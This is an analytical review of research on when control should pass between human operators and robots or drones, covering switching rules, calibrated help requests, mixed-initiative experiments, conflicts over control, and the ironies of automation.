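A supervisor can often take control without being asked, and a machine could take this into account. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a rule for doing so. The paper uses matrices because the costs depend on the vehicle's position and speed, but plain numbers are enough to show how the rule works.

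Let $S$, the saving from human control, be the expected future cost if the machine keeps control minus the expected future cost if the person has it. Each switch adds a cost $h$ for the person's attention and a cost $a$ on the machine's side. The override propensity, $p$, is the probability that the person will take over when the machine has not offered control.

| Option | Expected gain over leaving the machine in control |
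|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | $0$ |
| The person overrides, without an offer from the machine | $pS - h$ |
| Both agree on a handoff | $S - h - a$ |

An override is better than doing nothing if $S$ is greater than $h/p$, and an agreed handoff is better than an override if $S$ is greater than $a/(1-p)$. Relying on an override is therefore the best option only between those two values, and that range exists only if:

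$$p \ge \frac{h}{h+a}$$

Banik and Hovakimyan set $h$ at 0.3 and $a$ at 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6. For an operator with a propensity of 0.7, the machine should keep control if the saving is below 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.67 it can leave the operator to override, and above 0.67 it should offer a handoff. If the propensity is below 0.6, the machine should not rely on an override at all.

The paper's full switching rule seems to be wrong for operators below the threshold. For example, with a propensity of 0.3 and a saving of 0.4, it prescribes an agreed handoff that would cost 0.5. Under the paper's own costs, the machine should hand over to such an operator only when the saving exceeds $h + a$.

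The test was a simulation with no human participants, in which a drone descended to a target height over three seconds under either of two control formulas. The formula standing in for the human corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, and the researchers set its tendency to override by hand for each phase of the descent. Over 1,000 runs, the switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant machine control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, but the paper's conclusion gives much larger figures that do not match its results.

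A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error passed a fixed limit, did worst, with a cost of 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches. But the simple rule switched only 0.9 times per run, compared with 1.8 for the winning rule, so the timing of the switches probably mattered more than their number. No real supervisor could take over and hand back control that often in three seconds, so the winning rule's lower cost is weak evidence of how it would work with people.

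A real machine would also have to estimate the operator's propensity to step in. Banik and Hovakimyan propose dividing the number of times the operator stepped in by the number of opportunities to do so. But if the operator never steps in, the estimate is zero whether the operator is inattentive or is watching a drone that flies well.

### Choosing a level for each stretch of a path

Software can also look ahead along a planned route and choose who should drive each part of it. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried this with a simulated ground robot that could either drive itself between waypoints or follow an operator's joystick. The software divided the route into stretches and chose the level of autonomy for each:

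$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha} H(F, \alpha)$$

Here $F$ is the set of problems expected on the stretch, which could be uneven ground, interference with the robot's laser scanner, both, or neither. $\alpha$ is a level of autonomy, and $H$ is the robot's expected "health", a score that combines several signs of poor performance. The formula selects the level with the highest score. The researchers took the scores from earlier simulations and stored them in a table. The operator could reverse any change of level.

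The study compared this predictive software with Chiou and colleagues' switcher from the University of Birmingham, which reacts once the robot is doing worse than an expert would. Fourteen participants provided usable data. They drove the robot while judging whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes matched.

| Average per run | Reactive switcher | Predictive switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over control seen by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
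| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Time to answer a shape question | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |
| Time to finish the route | 171 s | 178 s |

Operators therefore disagreed with the predictive software much less often, and nine of the 14 preferred it. But it did not significantly improve the robot's speed or health, and operators took longer over the shapes, probably because they spent more time using the joystick. The one operator who preferred the reactive switcher said its mistakes were sillier and so easier to spot and correct.

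Ramesh and colleagues also hard-coded which entry in the table applied to which stretch, so the software never had to recognise bad ground. A robot in a collapsed building would have to do that from its own sensors, and its forecasts would be worse. The formula also includes no penalty for switching, so it could produce several handoffs in quick succession if the stretches are short. A penalty like Banik and Hovakimyan's would discourage this.

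### Measuring the operator's workload

Some triggers depend on the state of the person. *Adaptive automation* (2018), a study of distracted driving, lists five ways to decide when automation should start or stop: critical events, the operator's performance, models, physiological measurements, and combinations of these. Physiological measurements have the advantage of always being available. Heart rate and eye movements can be measured even when a supervisor is only watching a drone and there is little performance to measure.

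Several research groups have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In 2001, Prinzel and colleagues used it to move tasks between a person and a machine. According to Ramesh and colleagues, this lowered errors and participants' perceived workload compared with a control group. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, reported supporting results from realistic air traffic control.

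Too little work can also be a problem. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (2021) predicted swings in workload from recent events and the operators' own actions as they managed a simulated drone fleet, which suggests that sensors on the body may not always be necessary.

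The supervisor's workload is a poor trigger by itself because it doesn't show whether the machine can cope. If fog blinds a drone while its supervisor is overloaded, the drone has a reason to ask for help even though the workload reading is a reason not to. High workload would mean slower and possibly worse answers, so a reading is probably more useful for estimating those terms in the expected-utility formula than as a trigger.

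### Asking when uncertain

A robot can also ask for help when its software is unsure what to do. An influential method is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 for robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The model gives each possible action a probability, but these probabilities are often too confident. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the probabilities into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

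The designer first collects example situations in which the right action is known. For each example, a score records how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the right action. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 90th-smallest score. In a new situation $x$, the robot keeps every action $y$ that meets the threshold:

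$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the robot acts if only one action is left and asks for help if several are. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the search drone keeps any option with a probability of at least 30%. The supervisor tells it to check "the hut", but there are two huts. If the model gives them probabilities of 55% and 40%, the drone keeps both and asks which one to check. If it gives them 90% and 8%, the drone keeps only the first and flies there.

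The set will include the right action at least 90% of the time on average, if new situations resemble the examples. KnowNo treats all wrong actions alike, although flying to the wrong hut is less serious than flying into a power line. Lidard and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that accounts for risk, according to *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing such methods.

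Meanwhile, other roboticists used requests for help to train robots. In the DAgger family of methods, a person corrects the robot and the corrections become training data. ThriftyDAgger (2021) had the robot request a correction when a situation was unfamiliar or the task seemed likely to fail, and set the thresholds for asking to fit the limited amount of human help available. Fleet-DAgger (2022) extended the idea to many robots that share a few supervisors, ranking the robots by how much they needed help.

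Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, combined the two approaches for robot arms. They point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. Their own robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes those outcomes in words. An AI model that handles both images and text then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above". Conformal prediction again produces a set of options:

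- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person meant the left or the right.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to intervene, and then learns from the correction.

Separating the last two cases saves effort, because answering a question takes much less work than guiding a robot arm. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier methods that did not calibrate the checking model.

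### Missed and needless requests

A machine that asks too rarely will miss some occasions when it needed help, and one that asks too often will interrupt people for nothing. The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that the machine needs help, $M$ the cost of a missed request and $N$ the cost of a needless one. The machine should ask when:

$$q > \frac{N}{M + N}$$

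If failing to ask for help when it is needed does nine times as much harm as asking needlessly, the machine should ask whenever there is more than a 10% chance that it needs help.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, measured this trade-off on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. An AI model turned camera images and instructions directly into movements. The researchers recorded 160 attempts at tasks such as lifting a carrot, and marked every step at which the robot was making no progress and so needed help. They compared several triggers, all based on the model's uncertainty about its own output. They trained one on the marked steps and another only on whether each attempt had failed. A third used conformal prediction, with a threshold meant to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

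The figures below come from the average accuracy of each trigger's requests and are approximate.

| Trigger | Missed, per 100 steps that needed help | Needless requests over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from marked steps | 22 | 20 |
| Learned from failed attempts | 82 | 3 |
| Conformal prediction | 18 | 171 |

The conformal trigger stayed within its 20% limit but made a great many needless requests. It would be better than the first trigger only if a missed request did roughly 40 times as much harm as a needless one. The trigger that learned from failed attempts rarely made needless requests, but it missed most of the steps where the robot needed help. The first trigger is clearly the best of the three here, but someone has to mark every step by hand to train it.

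These results don't count directly against KnowNo, which chooses among a few actions described in words. A robot arm's errors often build up gradually over a movement, and a single uncertainty score for each step can hide this buildup. The first two triggers did better partly because they tracked changes in uncertainty within each step.

Karli and colleagues also moved the objects and added new ones. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, because the new situations did not resemble the examples used to set the threshold. All the triggers performed worse. The accuracy of the trigger trained on marked steps fell from 89% to 76%, and the conformal trigger was little better than chance. Disaster robots and search drones often meet situations that nobody has collected examples of, so a guarantee established in the laboratory may not hold there.

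### Learning when help is useful

Even a stuck robot should not ask for help if the person can't improve matters. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much with help. These estimates are close to the two decision qualities in Scerri and colleagues' formula, but the software learns them from experience.

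The software learned from 134 simulated missions in which robots explored tunnels. When a robot got stuck, a person, or a model of people, sent it waypoints. The software received recent information about the robot's speed, its surroundings, the area it had explored and the time since its last request. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to collect more reward. A request brought a reward if the person stepped in and the robot then explored more ground. It brought a penalty if the help achieved nothing, or if the robot recovered without help.

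Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the labels it gave to objects it found. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed fixed rules, such as asking when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned software to decide when to ask.

| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
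|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with learned requests than with fixed rules, although it asked about a third less often. Participants' workload was lowest with learned requests and highest when the robot never asked, because they had to keep checking on it. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions, and they rated the two kinds of request about equally useful.

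This evidence is stronger than most in the field because it comes from real people with a real robot, and the software had trained only in simulation. However, most participants were novices, and all of them worked in the same environment. Jiang and colleagues also tested only one robot, and leave situations where several robots need one person's attention at once to future work.

### When a machine does not know it is wrong

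All these rules depend on estimates that may be wrong. Suppose a search drone mistakes a frozen lake for solid ground and prepares to land. In the earlier example, the supervisor's answer was worth 4 units more than the drone's own choice. If the drone's software puts that difference at zero, the formula gives a waiting time of zero, and the drone lands without asking. KnowNo fails in the same way if the model gives "land here" a probability of 98%, because only one option stays in the set, so the drone doesn't ask for help.

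Calibration helps when a model's overconfidence also appears in the calibration examples. If the model often gives 98% to wrong answers in those examples, the threshold rises and the robot asks for help more often. But the threshold can't account for a hazard missing from the examples, such as a frozen lake. Yuan and colleagues found that even when every available movement was faulty, an uncalibrated checker might pick one instead of stopping. Adding a "none of the above" option lets the robot reject them all, but only if the checker identifies them as faulty.

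A better safeguard is evidence that does not depend on the machine's confidence. Jiang and colleagues' software tracks whether the explored area is growing, so it can detect that a robot is stuck even if the robot's navigation software reports no problem. Such checks work for failures that develop slowly, but they are much less useful for a landing on thin ice, where the first sign of trouble may be the crash. Making the drone ask permission before every landing, however confident it is, would help only if the supervisor kept checking the requests. Without such a rule, the supervisor has to notice the mistake and step in without being asked.

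## Who should be able to start a change of control: the operator, the machine or both?

A supervisor can step in unprompted only if the system lets a person start a change of control. Few designers would deny a trained operator that ability. It is harder to decide whether the machine should also be able to take or return control by itself, instead of only sending the operator a request.

People usually know more about the purpose of a mission, but they get busy and neglect a vehicle. Software can check a vehicle's progress continuously, but it often has no information about why a person is driving in a particular way. Mixed-initiative control, in which either can start a change, should combine these strengths. Experiments comparing it with human-initiative control, in which only the operator can start a change, have found it better, equal and, in one case, slightly worse. The results seem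 to best support letting the operator start a change at any time, and the machine only when the operator has stopped paying attention or is clearly in trouble.

### Measuring how far a robot falls short

Some of the most detailed tests come from the University of Birmingham, where Chiou and colleagues built the robot that an operator could drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. Their switching software needed a way to detect that things were going badly, whoever was driving. They used a standard route planner as an ideal driver. The planner works from a map of the building that leaves out unexpected obstacles, and calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error at time $t$ is this ideal speed minus the robot's actual speed:

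$$e_t = s_E - s_R$$

A robot often slows down briefly for good reasons, so the software smooths the error over time:

$$E_t = \alpha e_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.06, so each new reading counts for 6% of the smoothed error and earlier readings count for the rest. (This $\alpha$ is not the one that divides control in blending.) In the simplest version, the software switched control between the operator and the machine whenever $E_t$ rose above 0.07 metres per second.

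Suppose the operator turns away and the robot stops. The robot's acceleration limits cap the error at 0.1 metres per second, so the raw error jumps to that value and stays there. The smoothed error is 0.006 after one reading and 0.046 after ten, and it passes the threshold on the twentieth, so a single bad reading can't trigger a switch.

The error shows that the robot is doing badly but not why, so the software gives control to whichever party doesn't have it. This assumes that the party taking over will do better and that the operator will accept the change.

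Chiou and colleagues based $\alpha$ and the threshold on human behaviour. They replayed recordings of an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch, and tried many combinations of the two settings. They kept the pair that produced switches closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for any switch that didn't match one of the operators' switches.

This version failed in a small pilot. It reacted to too many drops in performance and switched so often that it got in the way. Chiou and colleagues replaced it with fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to more than one category. An error of 0.07, for example, is mostly "medium" and partly "large". The new software followed three rules:

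- If the error is small or medium, leave the driver alone.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the driver alone, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of a tight spot.

The published curves for "medium" and "large" cross at about 0.074 metres per second, so when the robot isn't reversing, the fuzzy version should behave much like the old threshold set slightly higher. The exception for reversing looks more important, since it is the only change that takes account of what the driver might be doing.

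### A win in simulation

Sixteen people used this switcher to drive a simulated robot through a small maze-like arena and back. In one zone, false readings from the laser scanner disrupted the robot's self-driving, so the operator was likely to drive better. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes matched, so the robot was likely to drive better. An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announced every switch, but the software made its own switches without requesting the operator's permission.

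| Average per run | Human-initiative | Robot-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 418 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Time for a set of ten shape cards | 40 s | 33 s | 35 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of driver | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

All the differences in finishing time were statistically significant. Under mixed and robot-initiative control, participants also worked through the cards about as fast as when they had no robot to drive. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

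The comparison with human-initiative control is seriously weakened because those figures came from the same 16 people seven months earlier, so they had already practised on the course when they tried the new switcher. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of control in an average mixed run, and none for four participants. To explain the whole 44-second gain, each of its switches would have had to save about 34 seconds. That is possible, because a robot left standing during a set of cards loses about that much time, but practice probably accounts for part of the gain.

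The comparison between mixed and robot-initiative control is more reliable, because participants used both in the same experiment and in varying order. They took 18 seconds longer when only the robot could switch control, but their workload was lower, perhaps because they did not have to think about when to switch.

The Birmingham group later studied the effect of practice in a 2019 experiment, reported in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023). Twenty people drove a simulated robot through a larger arena five times, half with human-initiative control and half with mixed control. Both groups got about 10 seconds faster. On the fifth run, the human-initiative group finished in 280 seconds and the mixed-control group in 282, which is no real difference. The researchers concluded that learning had caused part of the earlier advantage.

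With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the results also suggest that the benefit might be small because a skilled operator leaves the software little to correct. By the last run, the software started only 0.6 switches on average, and it started none when an experienced member of the team drove.

Machine initiative should matter most when the operator loses contact with the robot or becomes unable to drive, but neither simulation included those situations. In the five-run experiment, participants also knew that the sensor noise and the shape task were coming, though not exactly when. Chiou and colleagues reasonably argue that a mixed system would be worth having even if it were no faster, because it can act when the operator can't, but these finishing times don't test that argument.

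### The conflict for control

A second experiment by Chiou and colleagues put the same switcher on a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the simulation, drove it along a corridor and into a series of search areas to find a hazard sign and a victim in each. A toy meerkat stood for a live victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. On leaving each area, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

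This time human-initiative control was fastest on average, at 328 seconds, compared with 350 for mixed control and 366 for teleoperation. Only the difference between human-initiative control and teleoperation was significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting an operator hand the driving to the robot, but it provides no evidence for letting the robot take over on its own initiative.

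Chiou and colleagues blame what they call conflict for control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly override each other. Operators were supposed to stop in the middle of each room, where they could see everything they needed. Some drove closer to a sign to read it or get better light on it. The planner's goal was still the middle of the room, so the software treated the detour as a failure to make progress and switched to self-driving. The operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. The same thing happened when operators struggled to get past the box in the doorway.

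The same could happen to a drone supervisor. If the supervisor circles a warm patch to look at it from another side, the drone's progress along its planned route stops. A switcher of this kind would take over and fly the drone away from the patch.

The number of switches fits this account. Under human-initiative control, where only operators could switch who was driving, they did so 9.1 times per run on average. Under mixed control there were 15.1 switches per run, of which the software started 3.4. Operators therefore started the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than under human-initiative control. Operators undoing most of the software's switches would explain the increase, although averages can't prove it.

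Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already slow. Several participants found the software intrusive and felt unable to drive freely, although many said they generally trusted it. Others thought it was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

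A waiting period didn't solve the problem. After every switch, the software reset its smoothed error and could not switch again for a couple of seconds, but reading a sign or squeezing past a box takes longer than that. A longer wait would give the operator more time but also leave a neglected robot standing for longer.

### Giving the software information about the operator

The switcher could not distinguish a neglected robot from one whose operator was busy exploring, because both produce a large error. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added two kinds of information. One program used a webcam to estimate, from the angle of the operator's head, whether they were looking at the screen. Another estimated where the operator was trying to go, from the robot's heading and its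 distance from each place they might want to visit.

The new rules put safety first. If the operator looks away while driving and the robot is moving, the software takes over. If the operator looks away while the robot is driving itself, the robot stays in control. If the operator is watching and seems to be exploring, the operator keeps control, however large the error. The software uses the old error measure only when none of these rules applies.

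Thirteen people tried the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site with five points to inspect. This time the task included exploration, which made the test hard for the old switcher.

| Average per run | Old switcher | New switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Changes of driver | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
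| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

With the old switcher, control changed hands about once every ten seconds. The new one roughly halved the number of conflicts, by either count. Ten of the 13 participants had no collisions with the new switcher, compared with five with the old one. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant, but the test statistic corresponds to 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint.) Neither finishing time nor workload changed significantly.

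The collisions show that conflict over control is dangerous as well as annoying. An operator trying to regain control in a narrow space has less attention left for the walls. Participants who hit something while using the old switcher mostly blamed the conflict.

The software also needs a list of places the operator might want to reach, a drawback that does not show up in simulation. A team inspecting a power station could supply this list, but a team entering a collapsed building often could not. An operator who steered towards something unexpected would then again appear to have made a mistake.

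### Asking before taking over

Robotics researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory had already met the problem in the early 2000s. At first, their robot freed itself without asking when it got stuck. This confused some users, and videos showed what *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) calls "a fight for control" between the person and the robot. The team changed the software so that the robot asked permission first. The paper gives no figures for conflicts before and after the change, so the benefit of asking is the designers' judgement and not a measured effect.

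The Idaho experiments compared two ways of dividing the driving. In "safe" mode the person drove, and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. In "shared" mode the robot drove but yielded temporarily whenever the person moved the joystick. It could also ask for guidance, such as whether to go left or right around a blockage.

In one experiment, 107 visitors to a science fair, with an average age of 14, each had 60 seconds to find five objects, with no chance to practise. Those in shared mode found an average of 2.9 objects, and those in safe mode found 2.4. In another experiment, 20 teams of six people at a science museum searched a maze for three mannequins. The teams divided the work between drivers, navigators and camera operators so that nobody was overloaded. Teams took an average of 467 seconds in shared mode and 641 seconds in safe mode, and drivers tried to steer into obstacles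 less often in shared mode.

Bruemmer and colleagues conclude that a robot's initiative can help even when the operator isn't overloaded and the data link works. For beginners, the evidence supports them. But each participant had only one mode and could not change it, although the full system allowed this. The experiments therefore show that it can be better for the robot to drive by default, but they do not show that it should be able to take control from someone who is driving. A robot's initiative can also help more when the person drives badly, and most of the participants were children or teenagers with no training. The Birmingham operators, by contrast, had to complete an obstacle course without a collision before they could start.

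Conflicts also arose among the people. Some drivers refused to turn when their teammates told them to, because they thought it better to let the robot choose the path. Others overrode the robot or ignored the navigators. Deciding whether "the human" can start a change is therefore not enough for a team, because its members may disagree about it.

### One supervisor and 200 searchers

An operator can at least watch a single robot. Hardin and Goodrich compared adaptive, adjustable and mixed control in their simulated wilderness search with 200 robots, more than any supervisor could watch.

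In the first experiment, 12 people each ran four ten-minute missions, with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects on the map to keep them busy. The type of control did not significantly affect the number of missing people found or the probability that the search would detect them. With so many searchers, the mission progressed even when some were waiting for an answer. Under adaptive control the robots searched less intelligently but never stopped, and under adjustable control the supervisors directed them well enough to make up for the time they spent idle. The searchers also had good sensors, with a 50% chance of spotting an object on a coarse sweep and 90% on a fine one. The task was probably too easy to show a difference between the three types of control.

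In the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved both detection rates, to 25% and 45%. A robot searching without guidance was now much more likely to miss someone, so it mattered more where the supervisor sent it.

| | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |
| Rank for probability of success | Third | Second | First |
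| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Time to sort each find (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Under adaptive control, the robots covered the most ground but found the fewest people. They found many objects, but most objects on the map were irrelevant. Under mixed control, they travelled just as far but searched promising areas repeatedly, which makes sense when one pass has only a 25% chance of success. The probability of success under mixed control was about 57%.

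The advantage of mixed over adjustable control is smaller. The two versions tied on the number of people found, and the robots' initiative mainly saved the supervisors time. Supervisors spent less time giving orders and sorted finds faster, and no robot stood idle because a supervisor had failed to notice that it had finished.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge that the new detection rates no longer matched the models of search-and-rescue experts. Also, the supervisor in the adaptive version could neither direct the robots nor change their roles, so its poor result may show the value of human directions more than the value of human initiative. A version in which the supervisor could send robots to an area, but only the robots could change roles, would have separated the two effects.

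Hardin and Goodrich concluded that the robots must usually be able to make progress without waiting for a person, and that the interface must let the person quickly understand and change what several robots are doing. They add that the person and the robots need complementary abilities. In their study, the supervisor was better at choosing where to look, and the robots were better at covering ground systematically.

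The supervisors sometimes used their authority poorly. They often sent robots on long journeys instead of choosing ones that were already nearby, and giving them a map of likely areas made no difference to most of the results. Such mistakes were tolerable with 200 robots, because 190 keep searching even if a supervisor overrides ten unwisely. With only one robot, a conflict between the operator and the switcher delays the whole mission. This is one reason why mixed control may have looked better in the wilderness than in the Birmingham offices.

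### Trust and personality

Under mixed control, people must also accept that a machine may overrule them, and some may be more willing than others. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports questionnaires from the 20 people who drove the course five times. Under mixed control, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale between the first and last runs. Operators' confidence in themselves rose from 3.8 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.2 to 4.8. None of these measures rose significantly under human-initiative control, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

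Mutual understanding seems to matter more than trust. Under mixed control, operators who reported better understanding started fewer switches and finished faster. Trust in the robot was not related to either. This fits the idea that conflicts arise when the operator and robot misread each other, although faster operators may also have felt that they understood the robot because the task was going well.

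The personality trait in the title, locus of control, is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Under human-initiative control, people with a stronger belief in their own influence trusted the robot less. The study found no such relationship under mixed control. The trait also did not predict how fast people drove, how often they switched or how long they let the robot drive. Two earlier studies of shared control had suggested that people with a stronger belief in their own influence have more trouble giving up control. In one of those studies, they issued more commands and often clashed with the robot.

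These findings are too uncertain to guide a design. Each group had only ten people. The researchers compared dozens of pairs of measures and found four significant correlations, one or two of which could easily be due to chance. All the participants also had an average or strong belief in their own influence, which leaves out people who tend to think events are beyond their control.

The Birmingham data show that operators have a stable personal style of switching. In the simulation with 16 people, those who switched often under human-initiative control also switched often under mixed control, but how often they switched was unrelated to how well they performed. An automatic switcher that learns from operators' behaviour will therefore learn some habits that are unrelated to performance.

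### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is how well the software times a change of control. This clearly matters, since the plain threshold was unusable and the fixed error limit in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone simulation also did badly. Ramesh and colleagues' predictive software caused far fewer conflicts than the Birmingham switcher.

But the same switcher, with the same settings, seemed helpful in the simulated maze and intrusive in the university building, because the task had changed. The planner assumed that people were trying to reach the next point as fast as possible. This was true of everyone in the maze, but in the building people sometimes had a better idea of what to do, so a large error was no longer a reliable sign of trouble.

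Knowledge of the operator's intent explains this difference well, and Panagopoulos and colleagues' results support this explanation. However, they added information about intent and attention at the same time, so their experiment can't show which did more to reduce conflicts. Hardin and Goodrich's mixed system avoided much of the problem because it started a fine search when the supervisor confirmed a find, so the trigger already reflected the supervisor's judgement.

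Mixed control was no faster than human-initiative control in the building. Chiou and colleagues regard conflict as the main factor, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because Panagopoulos and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues both reduced conflicts sharply without their operators finishing significantly sooner. It seems more likely that trained operators already switch at sensible moments, which leaves little time to save. The 22-second gap may also have been chance, since only 12 people took part. Avoiding collisions is a better reason to reduce conflict than saving time.

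The right of veto is harder to assess, because a veto can mean two things. Birmingham's operators could undo a switch as soon as it happened, both in the maze and in the building. This did not prevent conflict, and a fight for control is a series of such reversals. The Idaho team instead introduced a right to refuse a switch before it happens, which lets the operator finish reading the sign without losing control. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe two other versions. In a 2017 system for manufacturing in confined spaces, control changed only if the party that had not proposed the switch agreed to it. In a 2022 scheme, the person and the software negotiated, and each conceded more as time passed.

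The weakness of letting operators refuse a switch in advance is that an operator who has turned away from the screen will not answer, and that is when the robot most needs to act. Operators also did not always need a veto. In the maze, participants under robot-initiative control could not refuse or undo a switch, yet they finished sooner than they had under human-initiative control seven months before, and had the lowest workload of all.

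When the machine may take control should therefore depend on what the operator is doing. If the operator is watching and steering, the software should prompt them before taking over, and should leave them in control if they refuse, unless a collision is imminent. If the operator has looked away or the link has failed, the software should take over at once and notify the operator. Panagopoulos and colleagues' switcher works close to this way, but it never prompts the operator first. But they compared it only with its predecessor, so their experiment can't show whether it would do better than a system in which only the operator can switch.

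## Why do operators lose track of a system that runs itself?

Software can take over from an operator who has looked away, but it will eventually meet a situation it can't handle, and the operator will have to take over again. By then the operator may have stopped paying attention, or may be watching the screen without following what the machine is doing. The automation may have hidden the first signs of trouble. The operator may also trust the machine too much, or have lost the skill to do its job. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. For example, an alarm can regain an operator's attention but can't restore a lost skill.

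### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known account of the problem and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with little practice. A search drone's software might fly it for weeks in calm weather, then hand control to the supervisor in gusting wind beside a ridge.

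Manual skill fades without use, especially the feel for when to act and how strongly. An experienced plant operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like the beginner. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether the plant is responding badly because of a fault or because of their own clumsy control. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation.

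Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later operators would never acquire. Similarly, a drone supervisor who has only ever clicked on waypoints has never learned to fly the aircraft manually.

Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. People controlling a process remember their own predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful than raw readings but take time to build up. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this and can only act on minimal information.

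An operator also can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer makes them faster than a person could and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

These arguments come from experience in industry and have few measurements behind them, but they have lasted well. The case studies in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* describe technology that had become faster and more reliable but still had the same ironies.

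### Attention and boredom

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can do it well for only about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Researchers disagree about why operators lose track of automated systems (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019, *Vigilance and Automation*). Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people, take away their sense of control, and may not resemble real workplaces. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes lapses more likely however good the display is, because the person monitors the system instead of controlling it. Military drone missions are often monotonous, and in 2005 Warm's group found that vigilance also declined in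 a drone task.

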